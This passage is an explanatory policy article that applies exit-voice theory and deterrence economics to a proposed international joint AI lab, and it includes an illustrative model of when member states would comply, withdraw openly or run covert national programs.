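# Do heavy exit penalties push members of a joint AI lab into covert national programs?

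## Joint AI labs, exit penalties and the three choices of a dissatisfied member

A joint AI lab is a proposed international body in which member states develop frontier AI together and limit or end such work outside it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which developers train on many thousands of specialized chips. Members would pool money, chips, researchers and data, share the resulting models, and decide together which to release. Advocates usually cite precedents such as CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the organization through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network in the 1960s. The promise to limit or end outside work matters more for the question of exit than the joint development does, because a member might one day want to escape or evade that promise.

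No such lab exists. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The states' share is computing time. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that they are studying a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year for five years. That equals roughly 11,400 chips running around the clock.

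EFAI meets only half of the definition. Its purpose, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, is to let European researchers and firms share resources instead of building everything separately in each country. This is a way to save money, but the launch reports mention no duty to close national programs and no penalty for leaving, so a member that also wants its own model can presumably build one openly.

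None of that autumn's other diplomacy committed a government to develop frontier models only with others. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration in November on protecting AI supply chains, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. Washington and Beijing had discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) states a common interest in building advanced AI safely.

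### Comply, leave or hide

Suppose a full joint lab existed and one of its members came to regret joining. The member's partners might keep outvoting it, a new government might think the old one gave away too much, or its generals might doubt that the shared models would be available in a crisis. That member would have three choices.

A dissatisfied member can comply. While complying, it can still complain, bargain and vote for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "voice".

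A dissatisfied member can withdraw openly, following the agreement's procedure and notifying the other members, and then build what it likes. It incurs the exit penalty, which is everything a state loses by withdrawing openly: forfeited payments, lost access to the shared models, sanctions, and political damage.

A dissatisfied member can also stay in the joint lab and run a covert parallel program. It keeps its seat, vote and access while doing work it promised not to do. It has to fund the covert program, but it faces a penalty only if someone finds out.

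An exit penalty acts on the second of these choices, open withdrawal. A high enough penalty makes leaving not worthwhile, but it doesn't change what the dissatisfied state wants. The state must then choose between compliance and concealment, and the exit penalty gives it no particular reason to comply. Whether many states would choose concealment is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how likely they are to be caught.

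Designers nonetheless have good reasons to penalize leaving heavily. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the main one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, because a developer without close rivals can slow down at dangerous moments, and he sees great value in being able to halt work, even for only a few months. A departing member with a serious program of its own could end that monopoly.

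In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they estimate it would probably be a couple of years before the next contender caught up. These estimates are based on the field in 2025 and apply to outsiders. A departing member would start from a better position because its researchers would take with them what they had learned in the joint lab.

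The expense of a joint lab also gives members a reason to want exit penalties. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the hardware cost of a leading AI computing cluster will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028, though they warn that the method behind such figures has significant limitations. A government that puts a share of such a sum into data centers, some of them on a partner's soil, will want assurance that the partner cannot leave soon afterward without penalty.

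### The exit terms in Article XV

The most detailed withdrawal clause comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a likely cause of human extinction. They propose a treaty to stop development, led by the United States and China. In the version that Scher and colleagues describe, members may not train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and need approval and monitoring above 10^22. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at about four times that amount.

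*Article XV*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, sets the terms for leaving the proposed treaty. The site accompanies the 2025 book that presented the institute's argument to a general audience. The treaty has unlimited duration, but a state may withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. Nuclear arms control treaties use similar wording. The state must give 12 months' notice to the ISIA, the agency that would run the treaty.

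The requirements during those 12 months are much less familiar. The departing state must cooperate while the agency certifies that, once outside, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI. Under the agency's oversight, it must move all its covered chip clusters, and assets such as advanced chip-making equipment, out of its territory into approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, the state can still face "Protective Actions" under another article if credible evidence suggests it is working on superintelligence. According to the overview by Scher and colleagues, enforcement might involve sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disrupting the development itself.

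As a deterrent to leaving, this clause is about as strong as one can be. A state that wanted to quit in order to build its own frontier model would have to hand over or destroy the means of building it, under inspection, before leaving. Open withdrawal would therefore be useless to a government that wanted the technology, though it would still serve one that objected to the treaty on principle or found the inspections intrusive.

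That second government is the one to worry about, and Article XV gives it no reason to prefer honesty. Protective Actions apply to a former member that builds. The clause adds no heavier penalty for a state that stays in, keeps its chips and builds in secret, so other parts of the treaty would have to supply one. Scher and colleagues call assurance against secret projects a key aim of the agreement, and they propose to provide it by tracking chips, monitoring their use and protecting whistleblowers' reports as a source of evidence. The scheme therefore depends entirely on finding the hidden program. The exit terms do not reduce that dependence and may increase it.

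One of the drafters, responding to doubts about these terms, says he is not an expert in withdrawal clauses, has little confidence in the particular terms and expects governments to negotiate over them at length. He argues that the terms matter less than the circumstances in which states would sign. States would join such a treaty only if at least some of their leaders were badly frightened of superintelligence, and the members would then work to keep AI hardware away from everyone else. In his view, neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing looks attractive, because a government would give up the chips that members use to run existing models and would either have none or face a coalition ready to disrupt its AI work.

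This seems right about open withdrawal. It is less conclusive about concealment, because the prospect of losing access to chips and facing a hostile coalition also gives an ambitious member reason to stay in and build secretly. The defense can be extended by arguing that leaders who truly fear superintelligence don't want to build it secretly either. But then compliance depends on that fear rather than on the exit penalties, and the treaty is meant to last indefinitely, through changes of government and expert opinion. The dangerous member is one whose leaders were afraid when they signed but no longer are, or who fear a partner's secret program more than their own.

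### What the proposals for a pooled lab provide

Proposals to develop AI jointly include little about how members would leave. The most concrete is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which has a plain-English draft treaty in an appendix. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Other countries could join and buy equity.

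In his summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text lets them train a model above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the superintelligence treaty, if the project approves and they accept oversight to verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Under a total ban, a member with national ambitions would have to withdraw to pursue them lawfully, whereas a licensing rule lets it ask the project for permission.

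The appendix has no withdrawal clause, so it sets no notice period and doesn't say what happens to a leaver's investment. MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics, so this may just be an omission. Judging by the rest of the draft, a leaver would lose its vote and the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. If it then refrained from large training runs, it would count as a non-member "in good standing" and would keep a fraction of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. If it trained above the threshold without permission, it would lose all of that, and the members would cut it out of AI-related trade.

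Forethought's draft therefore penalizes building most heavily and leaving less. This structure is more promising than Article XV, which requires a state to disarm just to leave. But a member who wants to build still has a reason to do so secretly, because building openly is certain to bring a trade cut-off, whereas a member building in secret can keep buying chips unless it is discovered.

The draft also makes some members harder to punish than others. Enforcement is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could block any action against itself. MacAskill proposes technical safeguards instead. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that no country could decrypt them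 alone. These safeguards would work against a member that tried to seize the joint project, but not against a separate facility that the partners did not know about.

Intelsat, MacAskill's historical model, may offer another way to handle the pressure. The agreements that founded it in 1964 were explicitly interim and ruled out separate regional satellite systems. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, kept the language of a single system but added a procedure for setting up separate ones. MacAskill's AGI draft borrows the two-stage form, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The 2025 study leaves open how to make members keep their commitments, especially if one gains a decisive lead.

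The *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues, which came out of Oxford in November 2025, is addressed to "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and hardware that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. It covers shared computing, cost-sharing, licensing and quick decision-making, but not how a member would leave. It also contains no duty to end national programs, and its "flexible participation models" would let members choose different levels of engagement. Its case for staying is economic. Abecassis and colleagues count about 79,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) across the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against more than a million in the United States. They judge that no bridge power could sustain a frontier program by itself short of something like a war economy. If they are right, a member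 would gain little by leaving. And since members keep the right to work alone, a member that ran a national program beside the lab would be wasting resources but would have no need to hide it.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two leading powers back a single lab. This would be the hardest case, since either country could plausibly develop AI on its own. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, examines how to design an international lab. A published summary covers the lab's rationale, functions, governance, security and contingency measures, and uses high-containment biology laboratories as a model. The summary does not mention withdrawal, though the full paper may.

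### Why a ban and a pooled lab differ

Scher and colleagues consider a joint project as an alternative to their treaty but reject it, arguing that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The treaty and the joint lab also give a dissatisfied member different reasons to stay.

Under a ban, a member gets safety from others' programs and can keep using existing models, but like everyone else, it gets no new frontier model. The coalition has few benefits to withdraw from a member that leaves, so it has to rely on confiscation and threats, and Article XV is designed around these. The reward for cheating is also large, because if everyone else has stopped at 10^24 FLOP, a state that secretly trains well beyond that may have the most capable system in the world.

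A member of a joint lab already has a share of the best system available. MacAskill proposes that the joint project fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and a covert national program would struggle to match those, let alone surpass them. But a covert program could give the member a model that no majority of partners could switch off or withhold. Most states would value that independence less than a more capable system, though a state that expects to be outvoted on something vital might not. The joint lab would also make a covert program easier to start, because it would already have trained the program's staff.

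Generous benefits are the lab's great advantage over the ban. They favor compliance by reducing a member's need for its own program. But they also automatically raise the exit penalty, because a state that leaves forfeits them, while a state that runs a covert program keeps them for as long as its partners believe it is complying.

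## What Hirschman's theory predicts when leaving is made costly

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) sets out Hirschman's theory of what happens when firms, organizations and states get worse. People who depend on them can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit is the mechanism economists study, as when a customer switches brands without giving a reason and managers see sales fall. Voice is the political mechanism. It takes more effort and can turn into a fight, but managers learn from it what has gone wrong, which they can't learn from falling sales alone.

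One of Hirschman's examples is a public school where the teaching deteriorates. The parents who care most about quality notice first, and those who can afford it move their children to private schools. These parents would have complained to the head teacher, so the school loses its best critics. It also has little financial reason to improve, since it is publicly funded. Hirschman concluded that a tight monopoly can be preferable in such cases, because the demanding parents have to stay and complain. He saw rulers exploit the same effect in Latin America, where governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

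Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that keeps dissatisfied members from leaving right away, which gives voice time to work. He expected members to be more loyal where joining had been difficult or expensive.

Much of Hirschman's theory supports exit penalties. If members could leave a joint AI lab without penalty, those most worried about its safety practices might go first, and the less careful members would then run it.

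### The threat to leave

But Hirschman also argued that although members who can leave are less willing to use voice, their voice is more effective when they do use it, because the organization knows it could lose them. A heavy exit penalty therefore keeps critics inside but takes away their strongest leverage, the threat to leave.

The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder later modeled Hirschman's scheme as a game. A government takes a benefit worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave (for a payoff of E), accept the loss (for a payoff of 0) or protest, which lowers the citizen's payoff by c. If the citizen protests, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the protest, in which case the citizen can still leave or stay. The government values the citizen's continued support at L.

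Suppose E is below zero, so that leaving is worse than putting up with the loss. The government knows the citizen will stay regardless. Ignoring the protest gives it 1 + L and giving way gives it only L, so it ignores the protest, and a citizen who foresees this doesn't bother to make one. If E is above zero, the citizen will leave on being ignored, and the government will end up with 1. It then gives way if L is greater than 1, meaning that it values the citizen's support more than what it took. (Even then the citizen protests only if 1 − c is greater than E. Otherwise it is better to leave at once.)

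In a joint lab, the unhappy member is the citizen and its partners are the government. An exit penalty lowers E, and once E falls below zero, the partners can outvote the member as often as they like and expect it to stay. The game assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. Real governments don't, so partners who are unsure about E may still give way, though a penalty seems to make that less likely.

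Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a costly step that an organization's leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Voice, defined as members' capacity to take part in setting policy, is also costly, but it gives them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. A member without voice can therefore expect little more than the minimum needed to keep it from leaving, and a higher exit penalty lowers that minimum. As the penalty rises, voice becomes more valuable to the member, but the leaders have less need to listen.

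### Closing exit without opening voice

Hirschman thought that organizations with heavy penalties for leaving differ in how freely their members complain. Members of families, churches and nations argue constantly, even though leaving is painful. Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and totalitarian parties are at the other extreme, because their leaders treat leaving as treason and complaint as mutiny. Members may not dare even to threaten to leave, since the threat might bring the same punishment as leaving. Hirschman expected these groups to be less durable, because members put off complaining or leaving until the decline is beyond repair, and then do so with destructive force.

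East Germany fits poorly with the simple version of the theory, in which less exit means more voice. The Berlin Wall blocked almost all exit from 1961, but open protest remained rare for most of the next 28 years because the state punished that too. Then, in 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, East Germans left in large numbers, and many who wanted to stay protested for change. Hirschman (1993) revisited these events and acknowledged that emigration and protest had together brought down the regime, although people had previously experienced them mainly as alternatives. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, later developed a theory of how the two affect collective action.

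The revision weakens the case for using exit penalties to get members to speak up. Members also need a safe forum for complaints and some prospect that complaining will change a decision. Under MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint lab, the eight smaller founders could complain freely but could never outvote the United States, so their influence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the chip-making supplies that several of them control.

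### The member who stays and says nothing

Hirschman's 1970 scheme does not include a member who stays, says nothing and works against the group. His silent member is waiting for things to improve. In the game, a citizen who neither leaves nor protests can do nothing else, and this silence is called loyalty and has a payoff of zero. A state with a covert parallel program would look just like the loyal member, paying its contributions and raising few objections. If a joint lab has no withdrawals and few complaints, its members might be content, or some might have stopped arguing because they had started covert programs of their own.

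A later version of the scheme, the exit-voice-loyalty-neglect model, adds neglect as a fourth response. Researchers have used it to study workplaces, among other settings. Employees who neglect their jobs stay but put in less effort, care less about quality, arrive late and miss more days. A member state can neglect a joint lab in much the same way, perhaps by paying late, sending its weaker researchers and leaving its committee seats empty.

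Neglect fills part of the gap, but the model treats it as passive, as when a dissatisfied employee puts in less effort. A state running a covert AI program has to actively secure chips, electricity, staff and a cover story. It does what it would have done after leaving the joint lab, but remains a member.

Selective exit better describes a member that stays in the joint lab while running a covert national program. In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), the legal scholar Joseph Weiler distinguishes total exit, in which a state withdraws from the European Community, from selective exit, in which it remains a member but tries to avoid particular obligations. He considers selective exit a much more common temptation in international organizations.

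*Alternatives to Withdrawal from an International Organization* (Weiler, 1986) describes three alternatives to leaving. An inactive member keeps its seat but stops taking part, as France did in the mid-1960s. An overactive member uses its seat to block a common policy, then cites the lack of one as a reason to act alone. Britain did this over fishing when it held up common conservation rules in the Council, where the member governments vote, and introduced its own measures in July 1979. The European Court of Justice ruled that Britain should have sought approval from the Commission, the Community's executive. A selective member disregards the rules it dislikes. Only selective membership can work in secret, because the other two tactics require acting openly. A covert parallel program is a secret form of selective membership.

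### How Europe closed selective exit

Weiler's history of the European Community is the best-known application of Hirschman to states, and its result is encouraging. Total exit was never very practical because the members' economies had grown too entangled. The European Court of Justice made selective exit difficult too. From 1963 it held that clear and self-sufficient Community rules were part of national law, which individuals could rely on in their own country's courts. From 1964 it held that these rules overrode conflicting national laws, including later ones. A government that broke its obligations could now be sued at home, and as Weiler puts it, a Western democracy cannot disobey its own courts.

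The member states responded by taking control of how the rules were made. The founding treaty provided for a gradual move to majority voting, but France objected before that move took effect and boycotted the institutions in 1965. The Luxembourg Accord ended the crisis in 1966 and in practice gave every member a veto where it claimed a vital national interest. National representatives came to dominate each stage of decision-making, and the Commission became something close to a secretariat. Weiler reads this as an example of Hirschman's theory, since states insisted on controlling the rules once they could no longer escape them.

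Weiler doesn't suggest that France provoked the crisis because of particular judgments, and he admits that hard proof is difficult to find. Charles de Gaulle's hostility to supranational institutions would explain a good deal by itself. Weiler's supporting evidence includes a 1975 paper in which the British government explained that Community law applied directly in the member countries, then immediately reassured readers that each country could block agreement on matters it considered important.

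Katselas (2014), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty in Investment Treaty Arbitration*, finds similar pressures in the treaties that let foreign investors take governments to arbitration. Investors had brought nearly 500 cases at the main arbitration center by the time she wrote. Some states, including Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, withdrew from the convention that created the center. Others tried to regain control from within by amending their treaties or issuing official interpretations of them.

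Exit was closed or difficult in both examples, and many states turned to voice while few, as far as these accounts show, turned to concealment. But both regimes had an unusual means of catching violations. An importer charged an unlawful duty knows about it and can sue, as can an investor whose factory a government has seized. Weiler points out that the Commission could never have monitored every national practice by itself, and that private litigants did much of the monitoring for it. Nobody who knew about a secret AI training run would be injured by it. A few insiders might report it, but there would be no large group of claimants with both the evidence and a financial reason to come forward.

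France's success also depended on leverage. Its partners needed it to participate, so a boycott worked without any threat to withdraw. This helps reconcile Weiler's history with the game, in which a citizen who cannot leave gains nothing by protesting. Closing exit increased the demand for voice, and France could make its partners meet that demand by withholding its participation while remaining a member. A joint lab's smaller members may have no comparable leverage.

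Weiler argued in 1986 that the Community should let a state withdraw, even unilaterally, rather than have it stay and systematically avoid its obligations. A universal body such as the League of Nations gained something from wide membership even if some members misbehaved, but the Community could not function that way. A joint AI lab resembles the Community in this respect. However, the lab's designers would find his advice harder to accept, because a capable state that left could end the lab's monopoly on a dangerous technology, a risk the Community did not face.

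### Leaving a treaty and breaking it

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer comes closest to addressing this question in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). He objects that scholars of international relations had tended to lump withdrawal and violation together as "defection", even though governments face very different consequences for each. Helfer defines exit as a lawful, public act in which a state follows the treaty's procedure and tells its partners that it is leaving. A state that breaches a treaty breaks its promise and often hides having done so.

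A state that leaves a treaty gives up its delegates, its say in future rules and its place on the bodies that share information and monitor compliance, all of which it can keep if it stays and breaches the treaty instead. But other members may respond to a serious breach by suspending their own obligations toward the offender, and international law gives them no such right against a state that has left properly. They can deny that state the benefits of membership and apply pressure outside the treaty, but such pressure is hard to coordinate, and Helfer expects it mainly from powerful countries. An ordinary treaty thus gives an unhappy member some reason to leave openly rather than cheat, because a state that withdraws loses influence but isn't punished under the treaty.

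Article XV of the superintelligence treaty removes most of that advantage by requiring a departing state to surrender or disable its chips. Damage to the state's reputation may reduce the advantage further. Helfer expects a state that leaves properly to usually suffer little reputational harm, but he thinks abandoning a broad package of obligations or a whole organization may do more lasting damage than breaching one commitment. Leaving a joint AI lab would surely be an exit of this kind.

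Helfer asks why any government would leave a treaty openly if it could cheat in private and probably get away with it. He counts more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Some governments want the publicity. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to force changes in them, and later rejoined both. Leaving is also usually easy, since most treaties require only advance notice, commonly six months or a year, and no justification. Heavy penalties would remove this second reason to leave openly.

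Helfer argues that exit can be too easy as well as too hard. If it is too easy, states will leave when a treaty becomes inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, will invest less in making it work. If it is too hard, states may refuse to agree at all, or they may agree and then commit widespread violations "if the costs of compliance rise unexpectedly." He describes a permissive exit clause as a safety valve for states that would otherwise become habitual violators. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer extends the warning to other tools that let states adjust their commitments, such as escape clauses and reservations. He also lists noncompliance as an informal flexibility tool, along with withholding funds and not taking part.

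The warning is based on reasoning about incentives, not on data. A harsh exit clause does no harm while members are content to comply, but it becomes dangerous when compliance suddenly becomes more burdensome than they expected. In AI that could happen quickly, for instance if a member came to believe that its security depended on a model of its own. The widespread violations need not be secret, either, since some governments break a treaty openly to get it changed.

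Helfer's own article also offers a counterargument. Restrictive exit terms discourage less serious states from joining, so the members of a hard-to-leave agreement may be unusually committed to it. If that selection effect is strong enough, heavy exit penalties could accompany fewer violations. In the later chapter, Helfer notes that scholars had made considerable progress on how treaty clauses are written but much less on how states behave under them, including whether formal tools such as withdrawal substitute for informal ones such as noncompliance. If they do, penalizing withdrawal heavily should produce more noncompliance.

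### From customers to states

Hirschman began with customers, who can rarely cheat a firm in secret. Someone who dislikes a brand of toothpaste can simply not buy it, and has promised the maker nothing about what they do at home. Employees have made a continuing promise, and because their managers can only partly observe whether they keep it, they have room to neglect their work. States have also made continuing promises, and they can hide breaches more easily because they control their own territory, classify their own budgets and can prosecute anyone who talks. The theory therefore needs to account for concealment when it is applied to employees, and even more so when it is applied to states.

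A state that leaves a joint lab still has to live with whatever the lab builds, whereas a customer who gives up a bad product is rid of it. Hirschman recognized this problem for public goods, since parents who move their children to a private school still live among the people the public school educates. This gives a worried state a reason to stay and use its voice. It also gives the state a reason to stay while running a covert program, because a member can keep watching what its partners are doing. Unlike a single customer, a state can use voice and concealment at the same time. Its diplomats may argue sincerely in the lab's council while its defense ministry runs a program they know nothing about.

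The theory also covers only dissatisfied members. A government might be happy with the joint lab and still want a secret advantage over the others, or fear that one of them already has one. Neither better voting rules nor lower exit penalties would remove these motives.

Hirschman's theory and its extensions predict that heavy exit penalties will lead dissatisfied members to hide programs mainly where voice is weak and hiding is feasible. Where members can block what they cannot accept, the penalties should produce quarrels, vetoes and slow decisions, as in Europe in the 1960s. Where members cannot block decisions but would probably be caught cheating, most should comply grudgingly, and a few may leave despite the penalties. Concealment should be most common among members that keep losing votes and are hard to inspect. It would count against the prediction if states with a real say in an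 agreement hid programs as often as states without one. If hidden programs were just as common in agreements with light exit penalties, the penalties would probably not be what drives states to hide.

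## A model of the choice between complying, leaving and hiding

Helfer separates the consequences of leaving a treaty from those of breaking it, but he doesn't settle how heavy one should be relative to the other. Economists who study crime have worked on a similar problem, since an offender can often choose between a lesser offense and a worse one.

### Marginal deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect more utility from it than from any other use of their time and resources. He wrote the expected utility of an offense as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms and U the offender's utility function. Raising p or f makes the offense less attractive. The formula covers one offense at a time, but Becker pointed to evidence that offenders switch between offenses,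 so the penalty for one can affect how often people commit another.

Stigler (1974) argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that if the law prescribes execution for a minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has no extra reason to stop short of killing. Similarly, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence," he wrote. Marginal deterrence is the principle that the worse of two offenses must carry the higher expected penalty, or offenders will choose it. The expected penalty is roughly the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100.

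Later work found limits to the principle. *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) studies people who choose how far to take a harmful activity while the authorities monitor every level of it equally. It concludes that expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A licensing rule such as the one in MacAskill's draft would similarly legalize the mildest national programs. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that graded sanctions steer people the law fails to deter toward less harmful acts, provided that every act carries the same chance of being caught. If the authorities can target their enforcement at a particular act, the best sanctions for different acts are equal.

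In a joint AI lab, open withdrawal is a lesser offense than a covert parallel program, if it is an offense at all. The covert program is worse for the partners because they get no warning and cannot prepare. A state that withdraws openly announces it, so it is far more likely to be detected than one that hides a program. If the formal penalties are equal, hiding therefore carries the lower expected penalty.

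### The three payoffs

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration. It comes from none of the works named here, and its numbers are arbitrary. A dissatisfied member compares three payoffs:

- Complying pays M, the value of membership.
- Leaving pays A − E, the value of a national program minus the exit penalty.
- Hiding pays (1 − q)(M + dA) − K − qS.

In the formula for hiding, q is the detection probability, the chance that the partners discover the program before it yields what the state wants. If they don't, the state keeps its membership and gets a share d of the program's value. That share is below 1 because the state cannot sell a secret model, recruit for it openly or impress rivals with it. If the partners do discover the program, the state loses both the program and its membership and incurs a further penalty S. K is the cost of concealment, which the state bears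 in either case.

E leaves out one part of the exit penalty, lost access to the joint lab's models, because a leaver's payoff already lacks M. The state is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average payoffs.

### When the penalty for hiding is fixed

Suppose S is fixed, perhaps because the founding treaty names a sum. Rearranging the payoffs, hiding beats complying when

(1 − q)dA > K + q(M + S).

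The left side is the value of the secret program multiplied by its chance of surviving. The right side is the cost of concealment plus the expected loss from discovery. The exit penalty, E, appears on neither side, so its size does not affect whether a state prefers hiding to complying.

A higher E can only stop states from leaving. Whether they then comply or hide depends on q, S, d and K, for given values of membership and of the national program.

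If A = 100, M = 40, d = 0.7 and K = 10, with a detection probability of 0.3 and a penalty for hiding of 30, then hiding is worth 0.7 × 110 − 10 − 9 = 58, which is more than the 40 from complying. Leaving is worth more than 58 only when E is below 42, so the state leaves openly below that point and hides above it. Raising E from 40 to 50 would therefore move the state from leaving to hiding, but a designer who judged the treaty by the number of withdrawals would think the increase had worked.

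However, states differ in how much they want their own program, which makes the exit penalty look somewhat better. If A varies and the other numbers stay the same, every state with A above 40 leaves when there is no exit penalty. With a penalty of 50, states with A between 40 and about 63 comply, those between 63 and about 116 hide, and those above 116 still leave. The penalty therefore makes some would-be leavers comply, but only those that wanted a national program least.

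Hiding can also beat leaving when leaving is free. If membership is worth 60 instead of 40 and detection is very unlikely (q = 0.05), the state with A = 100 gets 112 from hiding and only 100 from a free exit. It hides to keep both the program and the benefits of membership. The fact that a member has a hidden program is therefore not enough to show that exit penalties caused it.

### When the penalty for hiding rises with the exit penalty

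A fixed S is convenient but probably unrealistic, because partners that expelled a member for running a secret program would likely impose much the same sanctions and forfeitures as on a member that left. We can therefore set S equal to E.

With q still at 0.3, hiding now yields 67 − 0.3E. The state leaves if E is below about 47, hides if it is between 47 and 90, and complies if it is above 90. A medium penalty is the worst of the three, because a low one at least makes the state leave openly and a very high one makes it comply.

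A designer could easily choose a middling penalty. If hiding were impossible, an exit penalty of 60 would be just enough to keep this state from leaving, because leaving would then yield 40, the same as complying. A designer who overlooked hiding might set the penalty slightly above 60 and end up with a covert program.

Better detection removes the incentive to hide. At q = 0.6, hiding pays 34 − 0.6E, which is below 40 even if E is zero, so the state never hides. It leaves if E is below 60 and complies if E is above 60. With these numbers, the range of E in which the state hides disappears once q reaches about 0.35. This fits the 1992 note's finding about enforcement aimed at a particular act: if inspectors can make hiding risky enough, equal penalties for hiding and leaving are enough.

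A given percentage rise in q also lowers the payoff from hiding more than the same percentage rise in S. At q = 0.3 and S = 30, a 10 percent rise in q lowers the payoff by 4.2, while a 10 percent rise in S lowers it by 0.9. Becker reported that people with judicial experience tend to think the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of punishment, and in his framework this is true only if offenders like risk. The result here doesn't require a taste for risk, because a state that is discovered also loses its program and its membership.

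### The concealment surcharge

The partners can instead punish hiding more heavily than leaving. Let S = E + F, where F is the concealment surcharge, the extra penalty for hiding rather than leaving openly.

As E rises, hiding becomes more attractive relative to leaving, because a hider pays the increase only with probability q. For the same reason it becomes less attractive relative to complying, which costs nothing extra. Hiding therefore has its best chance of being the top choice where leaving and complying pay the same, at E = A − M. If it loses there, it loses everywhere. Putting that value of E into the payoffs gives the condition that removes the hiding range:

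q(A + F) ≥ (1 − q)dA − K.

In the example with q = 0.3, the right side is 49 − 10 = 39. The left side is 30 + 0.3F, so F must be at least 30.

| Detection probability | Penalty for hiding | State leaves | State hides | State complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | E below 42 | E above 42 | never |
| 0.3 | E | E below 47 | E from 47 to 90 | E above 90 |
| 0.6 | E | E below 60 | never | E above 60 |
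| 0.3 | E + 30 | E below 60 | never | E above 60 |

The required surcharge grows quickly as detection gets worse. It is 130 at q = 0.2 and 430 at q = 0.1, more than four times what the national program is worth. Partners may be unable to impose a penalty that large on a sovereign state. They could lower the required surcharge by raising the cost of concealment or making a secret program less useful. At q = 0.3, no surcharge is necessary if concealment costs 19 instead of 10, or if only 57 percent of the program's value survives secrecy instead of 70 percent. Chip tracking could help by making it harder for a state to gather chips secretly and easier for inspectors to notice.

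M does not appear in the condition because membership benefits have two effects that cancel. They give a state more to lose from discovery, but they also let a smaller exit penalty keep it from leaving, and in this setup a smaller exit penalty brings a smaller penalty for hiding. If membership is worth 60 instead of 40, with q = 0.3 and no surcharge, the hiding range moves down from 47–90 to 27–70 and stays just as wide. Designers of a joint lab can therefore get compliance with a lower exit penalty by making membership more generous, but this doesn't eliminate the hiding range.

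Large surcharges have another drawback if inspectors make mistakes. Stigler warned that convicting innocent people weakens marginal deterrence, since staying honest no longer keeps a person safe. Suppose a compliant member faces a 5 percent chance that its partners wrongly expel it and impose the full penalty. In the example, this risk raises the smallest penalty that prevents hiding from 90 to 116. It also makes membership less attractive to honest states.

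### Bednar's case for making exit costly

The political scientist Jenna Bednar comes close to the opposite view of exit penalties. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) models a federation whose member governments all gain from cooperation, but each prefers to contribute a little less than it promised. They cannot observe one another's cheating directly, only a noisy signal of the total. When that signal crosses a threshold, they all retaliate by complying less for a time.

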